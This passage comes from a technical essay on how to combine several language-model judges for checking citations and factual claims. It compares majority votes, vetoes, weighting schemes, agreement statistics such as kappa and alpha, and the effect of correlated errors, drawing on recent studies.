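By the same calculation, a majority vote rejects 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of supported claims. If any judge can veto a claim, the panel accepts a false claim only if all three judges accept it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But the panel then rejects 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of supported claims, because one judge's mistake is enough to reject a claim.

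A majority vote therefore produces fewer false accepts and fewer false rejects than a single judge, while a veto produces far fewer false accepts but many more false rejects. The effect on the person reading the flagged claims depends on how many claims are false. The next table applies the three rates to 100 claims, of which 90 are supported and 10 are not.

| Rule | False claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Claims flagged in total |
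|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| Majority of three | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Veto by any of three | 0.1 | 24.4 | 34.3 |

Moving from a majority vote to a veto stops about one more false claim and gives the reader about 23 more flagged claims to check. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a court filing but not for a first draft.

Another option is for a person to check only the claims on which the judges disagree. Under the same assumptions, all three judges would accept about 66 of the 100 claims, almost none of them false, and all three would reject about 5, almost all of them false. The person would read the other 29, about 5 of which are false. A panel can also require more than one objection before it reports an error. GauntletScore, for example, requires two readers to agree on a contradiction.

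A majority reduces false accepts only if each judge accepts fewer than half of the false claims. If each accepts 75% and they err independently, a majority of three accepts 84%. If the judges tend to be wrong about the same claims, a veto accepts a larger share of false claims than aⁿ, but it also rejects fewer supported claims than the formula predicts.

### Why a majority should not overrule a specialist

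The formulas assume that all the judges answer the same question, but specialists answer different ones. Suppose the answer in the English limitation example correctly cited and quoted a real contract case instead of an invented one, but still gave the period as three years instead of six. One judge checks whether the case exists, another checks the quotation, and a third checks the rule.

Suppose that the first two accept the answer 95% of the time. They are right to do so, since the case is real and the quotation is accurate. The rule checker is the only judge in a position to notice the error, and it wrongly accepts the answer 20% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, the answer can win a majority in three ways:

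- All three judges accept it: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.1805
- Only the rule checker objects: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.7220
- Only one of the other two objects: 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0190

The total is 0.9215, so a majority accepts the wrong rule about 92% of the time. The rule checker alone would have accepted it 20% of the time. Adding two accurate judges makes the result much worse because the program counts "the case exists" as a vote for "the period is three years".

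Under a veto, the panel accepts the answer only if all three judges do, which happens about 18% of the time. This is barely better than the rule checker alone, and only because the other judges occasionally object by mistake. A panel of three specialists under a veto therefore covers more kinds of error than one judge, but just one judge checks for each kind. The 0.8% in the earlier example depended on all three judges being able to notice the same mistake.

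A designer can combine majority voting with vetoes by putting three judges on each question, taking a majority within each group, and letting any group veto the claim. If each rule checker also rejects 10% of correct rules, this panel of nine would accept the wrong period about 10% of the time and reject about 4% of sound answers. With one specialist per question and the same veto, those rates would be 18% and 19%. The larger panel needs three times as many calls, and it will do worse if the three rule checkers make the same mistake about the law.

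Some citation systems already use a veto across different checks. *CiteAudit* (2026) compares four fields of a reference with the retrieved evidence, scores each field 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and multiplies the scores, so a single mismatch makes the product 0. A real paper with one wrong detail therefore fails just as an invented one does. *CiteCheck* instead has a model score the match from 0 to 10, with a middle range for references whose intended work probably exists but whose details are wrong. An editor would want to know which references fall in that range, because they need correcting, while invented ones need deleting.

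### Three tests of veto rules

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the strictest veto on database queries, in which a committee accepts a query only if every member does. They had 15 openly available models each write a query for each of 82 questions about an online shop's database. The six most accurate models became the judges. Each judge saw the question, the structure of the database and a proposed query, and decided whether the query was correct. The researchers tried all 63 possible committees of one to six judges on the 492 queries that these six models had written.

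Ullah and Serwadda ran each query on ten separately generated databases and counted it as correct only if it gave the same results as a human-written query on all ten, so they did not need human opinions on which queries were right.

They ranked the committees by the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of incorrect queries accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of just under 0.7. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best committees of two or three did slightly better, accepting almost all the correct queries and a little under 60% of the incorrect ones. Committees of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected many more correct ones.

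Adding a second and third judge helps less than the formula predicts. If three judges each accepted 60% of incorrect queries independently, only about 22% of those queries would be accepted by all three. The members of the best small committees apparently accepted many of the same incorrect queries.

Membership mattered as well as size. Committees that included OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often near the top, and those that included weaker models were more often near the bottom. One weaker model, codellama:34b, was no better than chance at judging its own queries. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous committees of strong models, and their results support these over a single judge. They didn't test a majority rule, so their results don't show whether unanimity is better. Five of the six models answered almost every question correctly, so there were few incorrect queries for estimating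 false accepts.

In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) used a veto to filter about 64,000 claims that GPT-5 had written about the contents of databases. The judges were Phi-4, grok-3-mini and mistral-small. They left out OpenAI's models because a model may favor its own writing. Each judge answered two yes-or-no questions about a claim, such as whether its label was correct, and two more if the label was "not enough information". A single negative answer from any judge was enough to discard the claim.

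This gives a good claim many chances to fail, because three judges each answer four questions, for a total of 12 answers. If each answer had only a 2% chance of being a mistaken objection, and the mistakes were independent, the panel would discard about 22% of good claims. The actual panel removed about 14% of the collection.

The researchers checked the panel against 150 claims that they had labeled by hand. Only four of these were bad, and the panel discarded all four. That is weak evidence of a high catch rate, since a panel that catches half of all bad claims would catch all four one time in sixteen. The four had defects such as a reference to missing context, but none of the 150 claims had a wrong true-or-false label, so the test could not show whether the panel would catch one.

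Across the full collection, however, the panel flagged 5.6% of the claims for a wrong label. If that rate were accurate, about eight of the 150 hand-checked claims should have had wrong labels, but the researchers found none. The panel was probably rejecting many correct labels. Theologitis and colleagues had plenty of claims to spare, so they accepted this and even told the judges to answer "no" when unsure. That approach wouldn't suit a lawyer checking 40 citations in a brief, who can't discard six of them to be safe.

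In the third test, Jain and colleagues tried a milder veto on their 14 lenient judges of programming feedback, rejecting an item if at least four judges objected. A majority vote did not correct their leniency and caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The veto caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

In a batch of 1,000 feedback items, with 7.5% invalid as in the study, the four-objection rule would catch 23 of the 75 invalid items, compared with 14 for a majority vote. It would also wrongly reject about 42 valid items and still miss more than two thirds of the invalid ones. Even rejecting every item that drew at least one objection would have missed 26% of the invalid items in the study, because none of the 14 judges objected to them.

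Jain and colleagues used human labels to choose four as the threshold. The best threshold could differ for another task or set of judges, and a designer without labeled examples has no way to find it.

In their study, missing verdicts also had a large effect on the majority rule. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, often because the judge had not repeated the feedback exactly or had left out a field. The majority rule required eight of the 14 judges to call an item valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as an objection. When the researchers used this rule to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. The four-objection rule counted only explicit objections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it, and its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points.

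### When one judge is broken

A missing verdict is easy to spot if the program records it as missing, but some programs record it as a score. In a study by Acharya and colleagues of panels whose judges give numerical ratings, the software recorded an unreadable reply as a row of zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one collection of rated answers and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time.

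A single outlying score can distort an average. If two judges rate a citation's support at 8 and 9 out of 10 and the third is recorded as 0, the average is 5.7 and the median, the middle score, is 8. *RoPoLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, which extends the median to several ratings at once. It treats each judge's set of ratings as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. The program starts from the average, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, calculates a new weighted average, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. A judge far from the others therefore ends up with little influence.

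Acharya and colleagues compared the geometric median with the average, using 13 judges and three collections of rated answers, and corrupted up to half of the scores. In one test, they replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random choices between the lowest and highest score. The typical error of a three-judge panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Without corruption, the geometric median increased the error by up to 6.4%, and usually by about 1%. With three judges, the geometric median can withstand one broken judge but not two.

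The corruption was artificial, apart from the unreadable replies that inspired it, so the test shows how well the method handles faults of this kind and not how often they occur. Taking the median also offers little to a panel that only accepts or rejects, because the median of three yes-or-no votes is the majority vote. A majority vote would protect the panel from a judge that rejects everything, which under a veto would block every claim. But it would also overrule the rule checker in the limitation example, because a lone specialist who has found a real error looks the same as a broken judge. A panel of specialists needs some other protection, such as regular tests of each judge on claims with known answers.

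### Weights and the labels needed to set them

A program can also give more weight to judges with a better record. Samsonau sets the weights in his tool by hand. A reference starts at 0.9 if the databases confirm it and the full text is available, at 0.7 if only the databases confirm it, and at 0.3 if they don't. Each mismatch in the title, authors, year or venue subtracts 0.1. A retraction acts as a veto, setting the score to 0 whatever the other checks found.

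Weights can also come from measured accuracy. One of the methods that Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested gives a judge with accuracy *p* the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 2.94. The 95% judge can therefore outvote two 80% judges. This is sensible if all three are answering the same question. With specialists it makes matters worse: the existence and quotation checkers, each 95% accurate at its own job, would have a combined weight of 5.88 against the rule checker's 1.39.

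A single accuracy figure also hides the difference in weight between an acceptance and an objection. Let r be the share of valid items a judge rejects and a the share of invalid items it accepts. If the judges' errors are independent, an acceptance should add ln((1 − r)/a) to the evidence for a claim, and an objection should add ln(r/(1 − a)), which is negative for any useful judge. A judge like those in Jain's study accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, so its acceptance adds only 0.25 while its objection subtracts 1.83. One objection therefore carries as much weight as about seven acceptances. With 14 such judges and 7.5% of items invalid, three objections would be enough to make an item more likely invalid than valid, which is close to the threshold of four that worked best in practice.

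Jain and colleagues went further and used the judges' error rates to correct the panel's overall estimate. If a share *g* of a model's outputs is valid, a judge should accept a share

P = g(1 − r) + (1 − g)a

and once *r* and *a* are known, the program can work backward from *P* to *g*. With human labels for the outputs of five models, this brought the largest error for a sixth down to 1.2 percentage points. The method suits someone comparing models. It is of no use for checking a brief, because it can estimate that 7% of the citations are bad without identifying any of them.

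All these weights depend on labeled examples, and more complicated rules need more examples. The most flexible rule is a table with a separate entry for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges that each accept or reject can produce 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so 100 labeled examples would leave at least 28 entries empty and most of the others with only one or two examples.

Zhu and colleagues compared such tables with averages and simple weights on four collections, using seven judges and 20 to 800 labeled examples to fit the rules. The simpler methods had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The tables did better on an artificial task in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, but only with enough examples to fill the table. The four collections mostly concern preferences and writing quality, so the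 exact results may not carry over to factual claims, though labeled examples are certainly scarce there too.

The problem is probably more severe for citations, because bad ones are relatively rare. The 150 labeled claims in Theologitis's test included only four bad ones, far too few to estimate three judges' false-accept rates, let alone how their errors combine. A designer who already knows that a claim needs a real source, an accurate quotation and a correct rule can write that requirement into the program as a veto. The designer can then use the labeled examples to measure how often each specialist misses the error it is meant to catch, and can plant errors to make up for the shortage of bad examples.

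## What does agreement between judges show?

Agreement between judges carries some information about whether their verdicts are true, but how much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only the judges' verdicts, not claims with known answers, which are scarce. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against substituting a measure of consistency for one of accuracy, because finding a judge's false accepts and false rejects requires known answers.

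### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two judges check the same 1,000 claims, with these results.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 940 | 25 |
| Judge A rejects | 25 | 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which both judges give the same verdict, here (940 + 10)/1,000 = 95%. Most of this agreement would occur even if neither judge read the claims. Each judge accepts 96.5% of them, and two judges who accepted claims at random at that rate would agree 0.965² + 0.035² = 93.245% of the time.

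Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.95 − 0.93245) / (1 − 0.93245) = 0.26

Chance alone would produce a kappa of 0. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement between the two judges about which claims are bad. Of the 60 claims that at least one judge rejected, both rejected only 10.

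Kappa becomes unstable when almost all verdicts fall into one category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators rated one quality identically 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of claims accepted. In the example, this estimate is 0.068, compared with 0.932 for kappa. The same 1,000 pairs of verdicts therefore score 0.95 on AC1 and 0.26 on kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures for this reason.

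Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which compares such measures for legal search, gives the formula as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, α = 1 − 0.05/0.0676 = 0.26, the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it also works for more than two judges, for missing verdicts and for graded scales, where a near miss can count for less than a large difference.

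By convention, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable, although some researchers require 0.8. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public administration, had three judges rate factual correctness and found an alpha of 0.68 for answers to questions but only 0.55 for summaries. An alpha measured on one task may therefore not hold for another. People often miss the threshold too. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), human raters of chatbot answers in the MT-Bench collection had a raw agreement of 82.7% but an alpha of 0.478.

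### The same agreement with different mistakes

None of these measures depends on which claims are true. Suppose the 10 claims both judges rejected are false and the 50 they disagreed on are true. The measures would be the same whether all 940 claims that both judges accepted are true or 40 of them are false.

| | All 940 are true | 40 of the 940 are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the set | 10 | 50 |
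| False claims both judges accept | 0 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Phi coefficient of errors | −0.03 | 0.59 |

In the first case the panel catches every false claim, and in the second it misses 80% of them. Only the phi coefficient changes, because it compares the judges' errors instead of their verdicts. Let a be the number of claims that both judges get right, b and c the numbers that only one of them gets wrong, and d the number that both get wrong. Then

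φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In the second case, φ = (910 × 40 − 25 × 25)/(65 × 935) = 0.59. A phi of 0 means one judge's mistake makes the other's no more likely, and a phi of 1 means the two are wrong on exactly the same claims. Computing phi requires labeled claims, and a low value doesn't show that the judges are accurate, since two judges that are each wrong half the time can have a phi of 0.

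If two judges make identical mistakes, they return identical verdicts, so their kappa is 1. In a test in *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on the label for each of 573 answers to science questions. The correlation between their labels and an answer key was 0.86 rather than 1, so all three must have been wrong about some answers, unless the key marked good answers as wrong because of their wording.

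Judges can also agree with one another but not with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three judges and three human annotators score reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The judges agreed with one another much more than the humans did (the judges' alpha was 0.41), but their scores did not closely follow the humans' average. The judges ranked the three tested systems in the same order as the humans, so they could still have been useful for choosing a system, but not for deciding whether a particular piece of reasoning was sound.

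Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question from the same model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Asking judges about the opposite of each claim can reveal some shared mistakes without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two statements, that sixty-one is less than seventy-two and that it is greater. If two judges both accept both statements, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is true. In tests on 15 openly available models, with a correction for their tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had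 both accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and looked correct.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual argument for larger panels comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that a group decides between two options by majority, that every member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with each larger odd group size and approaches 1. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time on a panel of three and 90.1% on a panel of nine.

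Keeping the judges from seeing one another's verdicts does not make them independent in this sense. According to the encyclopedia, votes can have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of thinking about it. If one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the next voter is more likely to be wrong too. Verdicts from language models trained on overlapping text and given the same prompt have many common causes.

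Applying the theorem separately to each kind of claim holds the common causes fixed, so the verdicts may be independent, but on some kinds the judges will be right no more than half the time. Suppose that each judge is right about 90% of ordinary claims and 30% of misleading ones, such as those that repeat a popular misconception, and that one claim in ten is misleading. Each judge is then right 84% of the time overall. If verdicts were independent across all claims, the majority of nine such judges would be right 99.3% of the time. If they are independent only within each kind, the majority is right on 99.9% of ordinary claims but only 9.9% of misleading ones, or 90.9% overall. As more judges are added, the panel's accuracy falls toward zero on misleading claims and toward 90% overall.

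### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges expresses this loss as a panel size. It comes from survey statistics. If k judges have equally variable errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ̄, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

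n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With φ̄ = 0 the effective number is k, and with φ̄ = 1 it is 1. The panel of nine models that Kohli tested had an average phi of 0.391 on its main dataset:

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

If the average correlation φ̄ stays at 0.391, the number of effective votes n rises toward 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, as the number of judges k grows. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes, and the next four add only 0.22.

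The effective number does not show how often the whole panel is wrong together, because correlations between pairs of judges do not determine that rate. Unanimous mistakes have to be counted directly. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 claims, and any two of them are both wrong on four. Every phi is then 0 and the effective number is 3. If the four claims are different for each pair, all three judges are never wrong on the same claim, but if they are the same four, the panel is unanimously wrong on all of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All the models tested failed together on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from pairwise correlations.

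### Nine judges and 3,000 items

Kohli's judges did a task similar to citation checking. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares from those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

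Two of the nine judges came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The last row of the table shows the simulated result of a majority vote if judges with the same error rates voted independently, after allowing for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
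| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel was more accurate than its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, which is fewer than the 11 ties Kohli broke arbitrarily. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel that included it. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel would have made it more accurate.

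On MNLI the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is a useful signal, but it is much weaker than it looks. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, while the nine judges here were wrong on 9.1%. On another 22 items every judge was wrong, but they chose different wrong labels. When judges can only accept or reject, they are unanimous whenever they are all wrong.

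Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy with better ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method uses only the votes to estimate each judge's error rates and the right answers together. Another method weights judges by their accuracy on labeled items. A third also uses the labels to measure how the judges' errors are correlated, and gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
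|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Weights from correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% |

The first two methods closed at most about 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent prediction. The correlation weights closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two answers, but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the replies left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94.

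Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test because identifying that member requires labels. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) measured how much this matters for models answering questions. The majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in 9.95% of all possible trios on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Picking the best model on half of the questions and comparing it with the majority on the other half raised those rates to only about 16% and 13%. The other two models outvoted a correct best model about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

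A large panel of judges can be more accurate than its best member. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven judges decided whether answers about images matched a reference answer. Their consensus matched the verdict of two human annotators on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The judges were unanimous on only 27.8% of the conversations. According to the paper, voting cancels out each judge's leniency and preference for its own answers. The judges were given the reference answer, so gaps in their knowledge mattered less. A source text may or may not have a similar effect when judges check factual claims.

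### Do the figures apply to factual claims?

Many of Kohli's items have no clear answer. At least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most and only 5 from the third on which they disagreed least. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" label. A judge that sides with a large minority of readers makes a different sort of error from one that accepts an invented court case. The 9.1% rate of unanimous mistakes and the effective number of 2.18 therefore may not apply to plain factual claims.

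Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On the 179 clearer items, the effective number rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, where the right answers do not depend on polling people, the effective number was 1.99, and the best judge scored 95.5% while the panel scored 92.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues studied true and false statements directly. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on false claims, the share of false claims that both accept is

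p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and either can veto a claim, 4% of false claims get past both when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the share is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8%. With a correlation of 1 it is 20%, because the second judge catches no false claims that the first misses.

Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for the yes-or-no answers of their 15 models across five datasets. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, two models both accepted 13.3% of false statements on average, compared with 9.3% if their errors had been independent. More than two thirds of the shared false accepts therefore came from the models' individual error rates, and the rest came from the correlation. For these models, finding more accurate judges would have helped more than finding more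 varied ones.

The results also varied widely with the material. On simple statements, such as the comparison of sixty-one and seventy-two, less than 3% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. On three harder datasets, covering reading comprehension, inference and the tone of film reviews, the figure was between 8% and 37%. Half of the statements in these tests were false, so the share of accepted statements that are false would be lower in a document with few errors. The models also answered without reasoning first or reading detailed instructions, so they are a rough guide to the judges in a real citation checker.

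### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Verga and colleagues chose judges from different companies, hoping that their mistakes would differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes differ, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out questions that either model got right because accurate models often agree simply by both being right.

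In the first collection, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Some of this gap is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than the different names suggest.

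Kohli found the same pattern among judges. Pairs from the same company had an average phi of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all cross-company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A citation judge that relies on its own knowledge could make both kinds of error.

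Even a judge that works differently may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text or reasoning step by step, and it costs a small fraction as much as an ordinary judge. The comparison used about 5,000 items that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

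One test took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets with graded scales, 84 errors per model, and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the median of the judges' scores did not clearly improve on the most accurate judge on any set.

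As with Kohli's items, some of these errors are debatable. On items rated by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, which would lead all the judges to make the same errors. And the Decider is less independent than its design implies, since it is a modified language model and its makers used a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of its training data. But Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with high reasoning effort and with more expensive judges, so a stronger second opinion from the same companies did not solve the problem.

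### Weak judges and agreement-based weights

If labels are unavailable, a program can still favor judges that agree with the rest of the panel. Apartsin and Aperstein built *CoEval*, a system for ranking models without human labels, around this idea. They first measured the reliability of the panel's average score with a coefficient that equals 1 when the judges' scores move together perfectly. If r̄ is the average correlation between two judges' scores, the reliability of k judges is

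R = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

If the average correlation between judges (r̄) stays the same, adding judges raises their combined reliability (R). But the two judges who agreed best had a reliability of 0.70, and adding a third and a fourth, in order of agreement, lowered it to 0.45 and then 0.40. Solving the formula for r̄ gives 0.54 for two judges, 0.21 for three and 0.14 for four, so the drop in correlation outweighed the gain from adding judges.

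This formula resembles the one for the effective number of judges, but correlated scores raise reliability, while correlated errors lower the effective number. Two judges that share every mistake have a reliability of 1 but count as only one judge. So a drop in reliability shows that the new judges score differently from the old ones, but we need labels to show that they score worse. In this case there was some reason to think they did score worse, since the four-judge panel included two very small models.

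Apartsin and Aperstein then weighted each judge in another panel of four by its average agreement with the others. This raised the correlation between the panel's scores and a reference measure of quality only from 0.238 to 0.246. The weights helped much more when the researchers added three deliberately broken judges, one that scored at random, one that always gave the same score and one that gave good work low scores. The correlation fell to 0.126 with a plain average but only to 0.228 with the weighted one, because the broken judges did not agree with the others and so received almost no weight.

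The method failed when the bad judges agreed. In a simulation with four competent judges and five that shared a systematic error, it mistook the five for the consensus, gave them all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that choosing judges from different companies makes such a group unlikely. The correlations that Kohli and Kim and colleagues found across companies suggest that this protection is weaker than they assume, although real judges rarely share errors as completely as the simulated ones did.

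On a panel of specialists, weighting judges by how often they agree with each other has the same drawback as a majority vote, because the rule checker would lose weight every time it alone caught an error.

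## Do panels catch false claims that a single judge accepts?

Panels catch some false claims that a single judge accepts, but the gain depends heavily on which judge the panel replaces. A panel usually beats its average member, but beating its best member is harder. Several panels have failed to do so, including Kohli's nine judges on two of three datasets.

Both comparisons are useful, because only a user with labeled claims can identify the best judge. It also matters whether a study reports false accepts separately, because a panel can raise its balanced accuracy by accepting more good claims without catching more false ones.

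### PARCEL recounted as a vote

In their test of court opinions, Demir and Canbaz counted how many of the seven models got each of the 3,396 claims wrong, but they did not combine the models.

| Models that were wrong | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 290 | 8.54% |
| At least 4 | 158 | 4.65% |
| At least 5 | 75 | 2.21% |
| At least 6 | 27 | 0.80% |
| All 7 | 8 | 0.24% |

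They find the steep drop encouraging. They argue that because at least some models get most of the hard claims right, a majority vote or a cascade (in which one judge passes doubtful claims to another) could substantially reduce the risk.

On all but 158 claims, at least four of the seven models were right, so a majority vote would be right at least 95.3% of the time. That is clearly better than the average model, which was right 91.4% of the time. But Gemini 3 Flash alone was right 97% of the time, making about 100 mistakes.

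The vote might make slightly fewer than 158 mistakes because the models chose among three labels. When exactly four models are wrong and split evenly between the two wrong labels, the three that are right win the vote. This could happen on at most 83 claims, and the models would have to split evenly on about half of those or more for the vote to match Gemini. That is unlikely, because on false claims the models chose one wrong label about three times as often as the other. Gemini may lead partly because it appears to have helped write the claims, but the next best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was right 95% of the time and would do about as well as the vote.

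The counts give only an upper bound on false accepts. A majority accepts a false claim only if at least four models label it Supported, so it accepts at most 158 of the 2,547 false claims, or 6.2%. The average model accepted 8.0% and Gemini 3.5%. The vote therefore also beats the average model on false accepts, and it could beat Gemini if enough of the 158 errors were not false accepts.

The maximum number of false claims that a veto could have accepted is much lower, at 8 (0.3%), because a claim passes only if all seven models accept it. But Llama 3.3 70B failed to accept 11% of the supported claims, so a veto panel that includes it must reject at least that share. Across three documents, each with 90 supported claims and 10 false ones, the veto would reject about 30 supported claims or more and stop only about one false claim that Gemini would have accepted.

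Leaving out Llama improves the tradeoff between catching false claims and rejecting supported ones. At most 27 false claims (1.1%) could have been accepted by all six remaining models, and rejecting a claim whenever any of the six rejects it would lose between 2% and 5% of supported claims. But a designer would need labeled claims to know to leave out Llama, and the same labels would have pointed the designer to Gemini.

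Demir and Canbaz are right that the models make different mistakes, but a majority vote helps only when more models judge a claim correctly than incorrectly.

### Adding a second judge to a good one

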